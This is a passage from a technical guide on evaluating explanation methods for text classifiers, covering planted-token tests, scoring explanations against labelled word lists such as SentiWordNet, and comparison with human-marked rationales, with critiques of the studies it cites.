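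Removal tests did not detect the plain gradient's preference. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every explainer because removing any token hardly changed the probability. The study looked only at the top term, but checking the size of LIME's weights would be a simple precaution. They are in units of probability, so they should all be tiny for such a classifier. If the largest weight is only 0.01, the list is not worth interpreting, even if its words look sensible.

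A second experiment used a task the classifiers could learn, which was to decide whether a text described causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared with its sentences in all six possible orders. The most informative sentence therefore came first, second and third equally often. The classifiers achieved F1 scores above 0.98, but explanations of BERT's decisions pointed to the last sentence somewhat too often, especially in non-causal texts. Those texts have no causal words to list, and the explainers picked more punctuation and words like "the" instead. Explanations of "not spam" or "not toxic" decisions will probably list similar words.

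### Adding a word to a neutral sentence

An evaluator can also create a known reason without training a new classifier. In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reported a test that added a clause such as "it was wonderful." to sentences without sentiment words. The explainers then had to identify what had changed inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

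The explanation methods ranked internal features of the model (patterns in its activity) rather than words. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a feature affected by an edit to the text above an unaffected one, so guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit added words, but only 0.520, hardly better than guessing, when the edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence.

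The deletions did affect the model's output. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the right direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, compared with 70% of the pairs with an added word. The paper suggests that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

These figures can't be applied directly to lists of words, but the same edit is an easy way to test such lists. Suppose adding "it was wonderful." raises the probability of "positive" from 0.52 to 0.90. An explanation of the longer text should then put "wonderful" at or near the top. If the probability barely changes, the classifier hasn't used the word and the text can't be used for the test. The deletion version of the test can't be used on LIME, because LIME can't list a word that is missing from the text.

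### Why ordinary evidence is harder

A planted token is easy to find because it has a huge effect on the decision. If its LIME weight is 0.50 and LIME's random deletion of words adds an error of about 0.01 to every weight, the token will rank first in every run. In an ordinary review, twenty words might have true weights between 0.01 and 0.03, and the same error would change their order from run to run. An explainer that finds a planted token may therefore still fail on such a review, though one that misses it is unlikely to do better there.

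Unlike a user, the evaluator also knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on planted signals. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing signals the user didn't already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background in an image. Explanations that give each feature a weight could also point to a planted signal that the model did not use. A test that only checks whether the explainer finds the shortcut would miss these false alarms.

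Using real shortcuts instead of planted ones would make the test more realistic, but a pattern in the data is not proof that the classifier uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the text contained "never". To find out whether classifiers used such patterns, they had a language model rewrite texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. This test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data, and it confirmed none for film-review sentiment.

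A confirmed pattern can serve as a fairly natural right answer, but the evidence for it is weaker than for a planted token because a rewrite changes other words too.

### Planting one in your own data

The team behind a spam filter with 10,000 training emails could add 2,000 copies of them, half with a planted token that means "spam" and half with one that means "not spam". Both classes need a token because, if only spam had one, the classifier could recognise other emails by its absence, which no list of terms can show. The tokens should be new to the data, and the team should add them to the classifier's vocabulary so that it doesn't split them. An ordinary word also works if it never appears in emails of the other class.

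After training, the team checks both classifiers on a few hundred new emails with planted tokens. Accuracy should be near 100% for the new classifier and near 50% for the old one. The team then runs the explainer with the same settings that users get. If users see six terms and an email has 120 different words, a random list would contain the planted token 5% of the time.

To check for false alarms, the team inserts the same tokens into emails for the old classifier, which never learned them. The explainer should give these tokens small weights. If a token gets a large weight, the team deletes it and checks whether the classifier's output changes before faulting the explainer, because even an unfamiliar token can affect a classifier.

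If the explainer passes, the team can make the task more like real text:

- Require two tokens together, and count how often both appear in the list.
- Use ten different ordinary words as cues for each class and put three of them in each email. With random labels, as in the beer reviews, the classifier can't succeed without these cues.
- Make the cue unreliable, so that it matches a random label only 80% of the time. A classifier that uses it well will be about 80% accurate, against 50% for one that doesn't.

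Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of trial before using an explainer on the real classifier. The result applies to the retrained copy, so the team should still run removal tests on the classifier it uses. If that classifier is a prompted language model that the team can't retrain, the team can instead add words that clearly signal the class, such as sentiment words, to neutral texts.

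## Scoring terms against a labelled vocabulary

A team can score an explanation by comparing its listed terms with a labelled vocabulary, a fixed list that assigns each word to the class it supports, regardless of the text. A list for film reviews might have "superb" under positive and "dreadful" under negative. This test uses the team's existing classifier and texts, whereas planting a token requires a new classifier and adding "it was wonderful." to neutral sentences requires new texts. Once the explanations exist, a program can score thousands of them in seconds. But the vocabulary comes from people or other software and contains no information about the classifier, which limits what the team can conclude from the score.

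### From a word list to a score

Researchers have published word lists for sentiment, but a team that filters spam or sorts support tickets will probably have to make its own. It could ask three people to sort the 2,000 most frequent words in the training texts by class, and keep each word that at least two of them put in the same class. They should finish before anyone looks at the explanations, because people who have seen the explanations are tempted to add the words highlighted there.

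The program then reduces the words in the list, the text and the explanation to their dictionary forms, because "comfort" in the list should usually match "comforts" and "comforted" too. Simpler software that only cuts off endings can merge unrelated words, such as "organic" and "organization".

Suppose a hotel review contains 8 different words from the positive list. The classifier labels the review positive, and the explanation gives five terms in support: "clean", "friendly", "lovely", "breakfast" and "Tuesday". The first three are on the list, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/8 = 0.375. With only five terms, recall could not exceed 5/8, so precision is the more useful figure here.

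"Breakfast" and "Tuesday" are on neither the positive nor the negative list. An evaluator who skips unlisted words would report a precision of 3/3 = 1.00 and overlook "Tuesday", which is the kind of term the test should catch. Counting unlisted words as misses is stricter, but it also penalises the explanation for gaps in the list. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator states it, but the strict one is safer.

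Terms with negative weights need separate treatment. If the explanation gives "noisy" a negative weight for the positive label, the program should look for "noisy" on the negative list. Checking it against the positive list would count a sensible term as an error.

### How many hits chance would give

Since 8 of the 40 words are on the list, five random words would have an average precision of 8/40 = 0.20. The explanation's 0.60 is three times as high. The probability that a random list has exactly k hits is

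P(k hits) = C(8, k) × C(32, 5 − k) / C(40, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 658,008 ways to choose five words from 40. Of these, 27,776 give three hits, 2,240 give four and 56 give five. Three or more hits would therefore occur by chance in 30,072/658,008 = 4.6% of cases.

That is fairly good evidence for one text, but the baseline may be too easy to beat. Suppose 20 of the 40 words are function words like "the" and "of", none of which is on the list. An explainer that chose at random from the 20 content words would have an expected precision of 8/20 = 0.40 and would get three or more hits 30% of the time. A second baseline that draws only from content words shows whether the explainer does more than avoid function words.

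A test on many texts should subtract each text's chance level from its score, as with comprehensiveness. Chance levels vary widely because some reviews are almost entirely praise and others mention one good thing in a long description.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a random baseline for short descriptions of patients. The reference set was planted sentences with real warning signs instead of a labelled vocabulary, but the comparison works the same way. Between 50% and 52% of LIME's top words came from those sentences, against about 33% for a random ranking. Some descriptions also contained alarming words that were irrelevant to the decision. These made up 12% to 19% of the top words across the explanation methods, below the roughly 25% expected by chance. A team can run the same check with a second list of words that should not matter, such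 as names and weekdays.

### Testing explanations with SentiWordNet

Chen and Ji (2019), in *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation*, used the word list SentiWordNet both to score explanations and to improve them. SentiWordNet gives positive, negative and neutral scores that add up to 1. "Truly", for example, has a positive score of 0.625 and a neutral score of 0.375, while "a" is entirely neutral.

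The first example is a review that calls a film "a truly moving experience". Two classifiers correctly labelled it positive. LIME's explanation for one was "a, moving, can" and for the other "perfect, comfort, truly". The positive scores of the terms add up to 0 for the first list and 0.625 for the second. Most people would also prefer the second list, but the scores are odd because the whole 0.625 comes from "truly", while "perfect", "comfort" and "moving" contribute nothing.

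To score a whole test set, Chen and Ji counted an explanation as coherent in either of two cases:

1. Its terms indicate a sentiment, and this matches the classifier's decision.
2. Its terms indicate no sentiment, and the classifier's decision is wrong.

The coherence score is the share of coherent cases. The second condition is meant to reward an explanation that reveals why a decision went wrong, but it makes the score depend on the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is 85% accurate, an explainer that always listed "the", "a" and "of" would score 0.15. If accuracy fell to 60%, the same useless lists would score 0.40. Comparing coherence scores between two classifiers is therefore fair only if the classifiers are about equally accurate.

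Chen and Ji then tried to make classifiers rely more on sentiment words. They copied training texts, removed every word with a clear sentiment according to SentiWordNet, and gave the copies an extra label meaning "no sentiment". For example, "I like this movie" became "I this movie". A classifier has to rely on the missing words to separate the two versions. They also tried a method without SentiWordNet, which replaced words with synonyms until the classifier changed its decision, and then removed the replaced words from the copy.

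These are the coherence scores of LIME's explanations. The CNN is a neural network that processes a few neighbouring words at a time, unlike the LSTM, which processes one word at a time. Chen and Ji tried the synonym method only on the CNN.

| Collection | CNN | CNN + word list | CNN + synonyms | LSTM | LSTM + word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
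| MR (film-review sentences) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The CNN's accuracy on SST stayed at 85%, and no classifier lost more than one percentage point on any collection. The study gives no coherence score for random words, so it is unclear how much of the original 0.65 is due to LIME's choice of terms.

Seven graduate students also graded LIME's explanations for 100 texts from SST and 100 from MR, applying the same two conditions but judging the sentiment themselves. With the word-list training, the CNN's explanation score rose from 0.85 to 0.92 on SST and from 0.84 to 0.90 on MR. A rise of seven texts in 100 could be due to chance. The similar result on MR adds weaker support than a result from an independent collection would, because SST and MR draw on the same review sentences.

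On the SST sample, the automatic score rose too, from 0.56 to 0.63. Chen and Ji take the parallel rise as support for their automatic measure. But averages can rise together even if the two methods disagree on individual texts. If people accepted 92 explanations and the program accepted 63, they disagreed on at least 29. Chen and Ji suggest that SentiWordNet lacks some sentiment words that people recognise.

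The same list was used to train the classifier and to score it, so part of the gain in coherence is circular. A classifier trained to depend on SentiWordNet's words will produce explanations with more of those words. The synonym method avoids this problem, and its gain on SST was 0.03 instead of 0.05. The students' grades are also independent of the list. So the improvement was probably real, but smaller than the rise from 0.65 to 0.70 suggests.

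The classifier improved, but LIME worked the same way before and after, so the higher score does not show that LIME's explanations had become more accurate. Comparing explainers requires keeping the classifier fixed. Chen and Ji's results allow one such comparison, between LIME and a method that lists the words whose internal representation is most similar to that of the whole text. On full film reviews, that method had a coherence of 0.23 for the original CNN, compared with 0.76 for LIME.

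### Where the labels come from

Software, rather than human annotators, assigned the scores in SentiWordNet. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani describe the process in *SENTIWORDNET 3.0*. The process starts with seven clearly positive and seven clearly negative words and follows links to related words and opposites in WordNet, a dictionary database. Classifiers trained on the definitions of these words then score everything else in the database. A final step passes sentiment from the words in a definition to the word it defines.

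In a comparison with about 1,000 hand-scored entries, the scores put 28% of pairs in the wrong order for positivity and 23% for negativity. These figures cover only pairs whose hand scores differed, and they count a tie as half an error. Random scores would get about 50% wrong.

SentiWordNet also scores meanings rather than words. In its first version, "estimable" had a positive score of 0.75 when it meant "deserving respect" and 0 when it meant "able to be estimated". An evaluator has to choose a meaning or average over all of them, and Chen and Ji don't explain how they did this. Their examples suggest that the choice matters. "Moving" scored 0 in the explanation above, but in another review they treated it as a sentiment word and removed it from "moving performance". They also removed "performance" and "is" from that review.

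Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They split 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases, down to single words. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions from very negative to very positive. The raters saw the phrases in random order and without the rest of the sentence, so that it would not influence them. The label of a single word therefore works like an entry in a labelled vocabulary.

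*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) reduced these tags to positive, neutral and negative, and measured the share of a sentence's positive words that were among the explanation's top ten. This is recall, and it is easy to score well with a list of ten because the average SST sentence has only 19 words. Ten random words from a sentence of that length would include about half of the positive ones. In a sentence of ten words or fewer, every explanation gets a perfect score.

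*Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead measured the correlation between the strength of each word's sentiment and the weight the explanation gave it. Random weights, used as a baseline, had an average correlation of 0.04, while seven explanation methods scored between 0.28 and 0.49. But the measure ignored whether a word was positive or negative, so an explanation could give "dreadful" a large weight for a positive decision without lowering its score.

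### Letting software decide which words belong

Most classification tasks have no published word list. A program can instead use word embeddings to estimate how closely a term is related to the name of the class. Word embeddings represent each word by a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers.

Rogov and Loukachevitch, in *Evaluating the Performance of Interpretability Methods in Text Categorization Task*, scored explanations by how similar their words were to the class name, giving more credit to related words near the top of the list. They divided the result by the best possible score for the text. In one example, a classifier correctly assigned a post to the baseball newsgroup, and LIME listed "inning, pitchers, not, maine, of, are, hall, is, reliever, pitch". Six of these ten words have nothing to do with baseball, and two of the six, "maine" and "hall",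 come from the writer's signature. The list still scored 0.75 to 0.77 out of 1, depending on the embeddings. Unrelated words often have some similarity to the class name, so a random list might score nearly as well, but the study reports no chance level. LIME also used only 500 altered texts, a tenth of its default, which may explain some of the irrelevant words.

*Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents TOWER, a program that judges each explanation without building a vocabulary. TOWER takes LIME's top terms and uses five sets of embeddings to decide whether each term is related to the class name. Cho and colleagues chose a cutoff for each set using 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs of words. TOWER then labels the prediction trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined. It considers only correct predictions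 and assumes that LIME's explanation is faithful, so "trustworthy" means that the terms are plausible reasons for a correct decision.

Cho and colleagues used about 1,600 classifiers to choose TOWER's settings, and they deliberately damaged the training data for many of them. They damaged some of the data by restoring the headers and footers of newsgroup posts, the source of "Posting" and "Host" in LIME's best-known example. This lowered the trustworthiness score by 0.05 to 0.13 for three types of classifier but not for the fourth. TOWER was more sensitive when they added the same irrelevant sentence to every training text in a class, which lowered the score by 0.43 for decision trees on the newsgroup posts.

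Three of the researchers also judged explanations from eight publicly available classifiers. Of the 328 they kept, they considered 293 trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undefined. TOWER misclassified 198. It correctly identified only 40% of the trustworthy explanations and 48% of the untrustworthy ones, and the researchers agreed with just 14% of its "untrustworthy" labels. Labelling every explanation trustworthy would have been correct for 89% of them.

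Excluding undefined cases, about half of the errors came from datasets whose classes were "positive" and "negative". Cho and colleagues conclude that words are harder to relate to a general class name than to a specific one. Embeddings are also weak on such classes because, as Socher and colleagues point out, opposites appear in similar contexts and so may have similar vectors.

### Keywords from the classifier's own explanations

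TOKI, a successor to TOWER, does build a vocabulary. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, find the keywords for each class in four steps:

1. Run an explainer such as LIME on training texts that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Pool the listed terms for each class and average their weights.
3. Group terms with similar embeddings.
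4. Keep the groups that are close enough to the class name as keywords, and mark the rest as non-keywords.

Grouping lets TOKI include words that are only indirectly connected to the class name. "Extension" may not be close to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is close to "computer".

To judge a new explanation, TOKI matches each term to the most similar word in the pool and counts the term as related if that word is a keyword. A vote across six sets of embeddings decides whether each term is related. TOKI then compares the total weight of the related terms with that of the unrelated ones. Suppose a text is labelled "sports" because of "goal" (0.25), "league" (0.10) and "Tuesday" (0.20). The related terms, "goal" and "league", total 0.35, and the unrelated term, "Tuesday", has a weight of 0.20, so TOKI accepts the explanation.

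Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on 8,086 correct predictions. All the labels are based on people's judgements, but annotators directly judged the trustworthiness of only 245 predictions. For 5,251 posts about mental health or hate speech, the researchers accepted an explanation if at least half of its terms were among the words people had marked as relevant in the text. For 358 film reviews and newsgroup posts, the labels depended on whether people could guess the class from the highlighted words and how confident they were. For 2,232 software issues, reviewers had graded whether the terms were related to the class and unambiguous.

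These are the results with LIME. The fifth column shows how accurate a program would be if it accepted every explanation.

| Collection | Predictions | Acceptable according to the labels | TOKI's accuracy | Accepting everything | Unacceptable ones that TOKI caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 358 | 311 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Mental health posts | 1,945 | 1,206 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 78% |
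| Hate speech | 3,306 | 3,002 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 66% |
| Software issues | 2,232 | 2,187 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 69% |
| Six collections, judged directly | 245 | 226 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 74% |

Accuracy overstates TOKI's performance because most explanations were acceptable. In the last row, TOKI rejected 14 of the 19 unacceptable explanations, but also 14 acceptable ones. This is still useful to a developer, who could find most of the unacceptable explanations by reading 28 instead of 245. For software issues, only about 28% of the rejected explanations were unacceptable.

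The keywords made a large difference. When TOKI compared terms only with the class name, much as TOWER does, its accuracy was between 0.10 and 0.42. On hate speech, this version rejected almost all explanations, including nearly 99% of the acceptable ones.

Running LIME on the training texts takes the most time. Finding the keywords for the six collections in the last row took about 13 days on a laptop, but a team has to do this only once for each classifier.

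### Missing words, negation and context

A fixed list may lack some words. Film critics use "brisk" as praise and "dry" as criticism, but a general list may treat both as neutral. New slang and misspellings such as "gr8" cause the same problem, which is often worse in the social media posts that moderators have to judge.

Negation is harder to fix. In "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", an example from Socher and colleagues, several words are positive but the sentence is negative. A classifier may have used "cleverness" correctly as part of the complaint, but a word list would count it as evidence for the wrong class. Explanations can also miss the negation. In a negative review shown by Huang and Chan, some explanation methods picked out "positive" from the phrase "very little positive" without the words that reverse it.

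Adding phrases such as "not good" to the list helps if the explainer can return phrases. Another common remedy is to switch a word's class when "not" or "never" comes shortly before it. Neither would catch every case. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses the phrase "used to be my favorite", in which "favorite" is positive but the neutral words "used to be" make the phrase negative.

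Whether a word indicates a class can depend on the subject of the text. Suppose a list for detecting threats contains "kill", and someone asks a programming forum how to kill a frozen process. If the classifier labels the question a threat because of "kill", an explanation consisting of that word scores perfectly, though nobody who read the question would accept it as a reason. Nguyen Tung and colleagues give the example of "bank", which is related to economics in a sentence about small firms but not in one about a river. Having people mark the relevant words in each text avoids this problem but costs much more.

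### A perfect score without the classifier

The most serious limitation is that the score cannot measure faithfulness, even if the list is complete. A program could search each text for listed words and present them as the explanation. It would have a precision of 1.00 on every text with a listed word, without ever running the classifier. The score measures plausibility only indirectly, because people or software judged the words in advance and nobody judged the explanation as a whole.

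A faithful explanation can also score zero. LIME's list for the atheist newsgroup post is an example, since no sensible vocabulary for atheism would include "Posting" or "Host". An evaluator who chose an explainer by this score would reject the one that revealed the classifier's reliance on these irrelevant words.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a BERT classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review negative and LIME's top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words changed the label to positive, although the review still contained complaints such as "too slow" and "give up". Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review made the classifier label it negative. The words would have scored badly against any list of negative terms, but the edits showed that the classifier used them.

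A low score is therefore a good reason to read an explanation, and the unlisted terms are often the most informative part. A team with 5,000 explanations could count how often each unlisted term appears and read the 50 most frequent. Some will be ordinary reasons that belong on the list, like "breakfast" in a hotel review. If a term has no obvious link to the label, like "Tuesday", the team can delete it from the texts and run the classifier again.

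## Comparing terms with words marked in each text

A labelled vocabulary would mark "kill" as a sign of a threat even in a question about how to kill a frozen process, but a person who reads the whole question would not. A human rationale is the set of words that a person marks in a text as the reason for its class. Once people have marked the texts, a program can compare any explanation with their marks. The result measures plausibility, although some recent studies present it as evidence of faithfulness.

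### Collecting the marks

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, built an early collection of this kind. Two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in 20 Newsgroups posts, 100 about electronics and 100 about medicine. They were told to highlight words without which a reader could not recognise the topic. Taken literally, this instruction would leave many posts unmarked, because a post that mentions both "voltage" and "capacitor" is still recognisable if either word is removed. Asking for every word that supports the class is safer.

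The experts did not see any explanations while they worked. Mohseni and Ragan point out that people who review an existing explanation may be biased by it, and that their opinions apply only to that explanation. Independent marks can be reused for any explainer. The study reports LIME's precision (0.39) and recall (0.58) on the benchmark's images, but not on the newsgroup posts.

Marks can be incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues note that the rationales in their benchmark generally contain enough evidence for the class but not necessarily all of it. An explanation can then lose precision for listing a relevant word that nobody marked. They paid for more complete marks on some of their test texts. They also cite research in which asking people to mark their reasons while labelling texts added little work, at least for some tasks. A team already planning to label texts should therefore collect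 labels and marks together.

### One review, five scores

Suppose a classifier labels "The soup arrived cold and our waiter seemed rude" as negative. A person marks "cold" and "waiter seemed rude" as the reasons. The explanation ranks the nine words in the order cold, soup, rude, waiter, arrived, seemed, our, the, and. Users see the first four words in this ranking.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
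|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Precision 3/4, recall 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 3 words in both sets / 5 words in either | 0.60 |
| IoU F1 | 1 of 4 listed fragments and 1 of 2 marked passages match | 0.33 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 | 0.77 |
| Area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) | 16 of 20 pairs in the right order | 0.80 |

IoU F1 compares passages instead of single words. DeYoung and colleagues count a match when the IoU of two passages is above 0.5. "Cold" matches exactly. The list lacks "seemed", so "waiter" and "rude" are separate fragments. Each covers only a third of the marked phrase, so neither counts. This score therefore penalizes LIME for listing single words.

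The last two scores use the whole ranking, so they don't depend on where the list ends. A common way to calculate AUPRC is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each marked word, and average those values. ROC-AUC is the fraction of all pairs of one marked and one unmarked word in which the marked word ranks higher.

The metrics also have different chance levels. Here, four words picked at random would average 0.44 on token F1, and a random ordering of the words would average 0.57 on AUPRC and 0.50 on ROC-AUC. In long texts with few marked words, the chance level of AUPRC falls to about the share of words marked. For the medical trials in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, this chance level was only 0.014.

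Some studies count characters instead of words, which gives long words more influence. *Explaining the Predictions of Text Toxicity Classifiers* (Sjöstedt, 2021) compared LIME's terms with passages that annotators had marked as toxic. In one comment, the annotators had marked "Mexicans", "rapists" and "drug dealers", and LIME listed only the first two. Recall was 15 of 27 characters and F1 was 0.71, whereas counting words would give a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.67.

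Sjöstedt used LIME to explain five classifiers' predictions on the same comments. The explanations of an LSTM had high recall and low precision, while those of a naive Bayes classifier had low recall and high precision. The overlap score therefore depends on the classifier as well as the explainer.

### When annotators disagree

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, show a post attacking supporters of illegal immigration. Three people marked these words in it:

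| Word | Annotators who marked it |
|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | All three |
| illegal, liberal | Two |
| culture, refugees, idiot | One |

A hard rationale keeps only the words that most annotators marked, which here leaves six. The union keeps all nine words that at least one annotator marked. A soft rationale weights each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "immigration" counts as 1, "illegal" as 0.67 and "idiot" as 0.33.

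The choice can decide which explanation scores higher. One of the study's classifiers gave exactly the six majority words as its explanation, and another gave all nine. Their F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.80 against the majority, and 0.80 and 1.00 against the union. If each word counts in proportion to the share of annotators who marked it, the scores are almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.83.

The annotators also disagreed about the class. The one who marked "idiot" called the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech. "Idiot" may be a good reason to call the post offensive but a poor reason to call it hate speech, so pooling everyone's marks can mix reasons for different classes. When annotators disagree on the label, it is better to compare the explanation only with the marks of those who chose the predicted class.

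Muscato and colleagues tested how hard and soft labels and rationales affect training. A hard label is the majority's choice, while a soft label is a set of probabilities, such as 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive. They used 20,000 English posts with three annotators each and 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments with two. Agreement on the marked words, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows for any number of annotators), was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments. They trained BERT classifiers to give more attention to the words people had marked, and used the attention weights as the explanation.

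These are results for one training method with hard labels and rationales, and for the better of its two published soft versions:

| Data | Training | Token F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hard | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| English | Soft | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Portuguese | Hard | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Portuguese | Soft | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

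On the English posts, soft training lowered accuracy on the majority label from 69.6% to 68.4%. But it raised a soft version of accuracy, which compares the classifier's probabilities with the annotators' votes, from 0.64 to 0.69. That gain is worth the drop in majority-label accuracy for a team that wants to know when people would disagree about a post.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer labels and rationales generally do better. The table supports this only for the English posts, where people disagreed more. The training method mattered at least as much, since the other soft version had a token F1 of 0.47 in English and 0.32 in Portuguese. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

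The scores were often inconsistent with each other. Across the English classifiers, IoU F1 and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01, and the highest IoU F1, 0.56, came from a version that learned from tokens picked at random. Muscato and colleagues define IoU F1 as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which always equals token F1 for a single text. For the soup review, it gives 1.20/1.60 = 0.75. Their results for IoU F1 and token F1 differ widely, so they must have calculated IoU F1 some other way, probably with the 0.5 threshold that they also mention.

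When annotators disagree, the practical solution is to keep every annotator's marks and report scores against both the majority and the union. The annotators' agreement with one another is a useful benchmark. In the immigration post, the F1 scores between pairs of annotators are 0.91, 0.71 and 0.62, an average of 0.75. An explanation that scores 0.75 against single annotators agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, so there is little point in demanding a higher score.

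### LIME-LLM and the meaning of "fidelity"

Mihaila and colleagues designed LIME-LLM to get better explanations from fluent altered texts. It first selects which words to keep. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, must leave those words unchanged and replace the rest. The replacements should preserve the class in half of the 20 altered texts and push the text towards a different class in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

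These are the ROC-AUC scores against human rationales for 50 film reviews (SST-2), 50 abusive posts (HateXplain) and 50 ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), all correctly classified:

| Explainer | Film reviews | Abusive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

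LIME-LLM came first on all three, but its lead depends on the score and the language model used. On film reviews, SHAP had a higher AUPRC (0.46 to 0.43), and LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.58 with GPT-4.1.

LIME's results look wrong. A score of 0.26 is far below chance, so LIME consistently ranked the marked words near the bottom. This would happen if the weights were for the opposite class. Mihaila and colleagues report using LIME's default parameters, and by default the package explains the class numbered 1. In CoLA that class is "acceptable", but every sentence in the test was unacceptable. If so, LIME's true score on CoLA would be about 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, well above LIME-LLM's 0.60. The same error would also explain the 0.51 on film reviews, where half the texts were positive and half negative. Running LIME again for the predicted class would show whether this is the cause. The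 kernel width also needs checking, because the paper gives it as 0.75 and the package's default for text is 25.

The human marks on SST-2 and CoLA are less independent than they seem. According to the main text, two annotators labelled the texts independently, but according to the appendix, they verified rationales that a language model had written. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. People who start from the same suggestions tend to agree, as Mohseni and Ragan's warning about bias implies. If the suggestions came from an earlier Claude model, as the appendix indicates, they may also favour an explainer that relies on Claude. For HateXplain, where three people marked the posts themselves, agreement was 0.46.

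Mihaila and colleagues call agreement with human rationales "explanation fidelity", and in one caption they call it faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues had used "local fidelity" for how well an explanation matches the classifier's behaviour. None of the agreement scores in Mihaila and colleagues' study measures that match, and the study has no removal test. Even if LIME's scores were corrected, the comparison would show only which explainer picks words that people find reasonable.

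### Training an explainer to agree with people

If the goal is agreement with people, an explainer can be trained for it directly. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) presents ExpNet, a small neural network that predicts which words people would mark. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from the last attention layer of a BERT classifier. These numbers describe how strongly the token and the classifier's summary of the text attend to each other. ExpNet learned from rationales for two tasks and then explained decisions on a third, using the same three collections as LIME-LLM.

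Mihaila argues for comparing explanations with human rationales, first citing the familiar weaknesses of removal tests: unnatural text, redundant evidence and the lack of a right answer to check the result against. Human rationales provide that answer, and in medicine or law an explanation is of little use if people can't understand it. ExpNet is also faster than LIME, explaining 13.9 texts per second compared with 0.12.

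| Explainer | SST-2 (token F1) | CoLA (token F1) | HateXplain (token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Best other method | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ExpNet | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Part of this lead comes from the length of the lists. The other methods had to list a fixed number of words, up to 3 on SST-2, 15 on CoLA and 9 on HateXplain, while ExpNet determined its own number. Many CoLA sentences have fewer than 15 words. Several methods had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.22 there, so they had listed practically every word. On SST-2, ExpNet listed more than twice as many words as people had marked.

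The random baseline's published F1 on CoLA also seems too high. It is 0.39, higher than every method except ExpNet. But if people marked 22% of the words, marking every word would give an F1 of only 2 × 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.36, and random marking can't do better on average. The baseline's CoLA and HateXplain figures may have been swapped. Whichever figure is right for HateXplain, 0.39 or 0.29, it is at least as high as the scores of LIME and SHAP there, so neither method did better than random marking on those posts.

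The main objection to ExpNet is that it is trained to pick the words people would mark, whether or not the classifier relied on them. Suppose a classifier labels a post atheist because of the header word "Posting". No annotator would mark that word, so an explainer trained on annotators' marks learns to leave it out and list "God" instead. The explanation would then hide the fault that a developer needs to find. ExpNet takes the classifier's attention as input, so its output depends partly on the classifier, but its training does not require it to identify what drove the decision.

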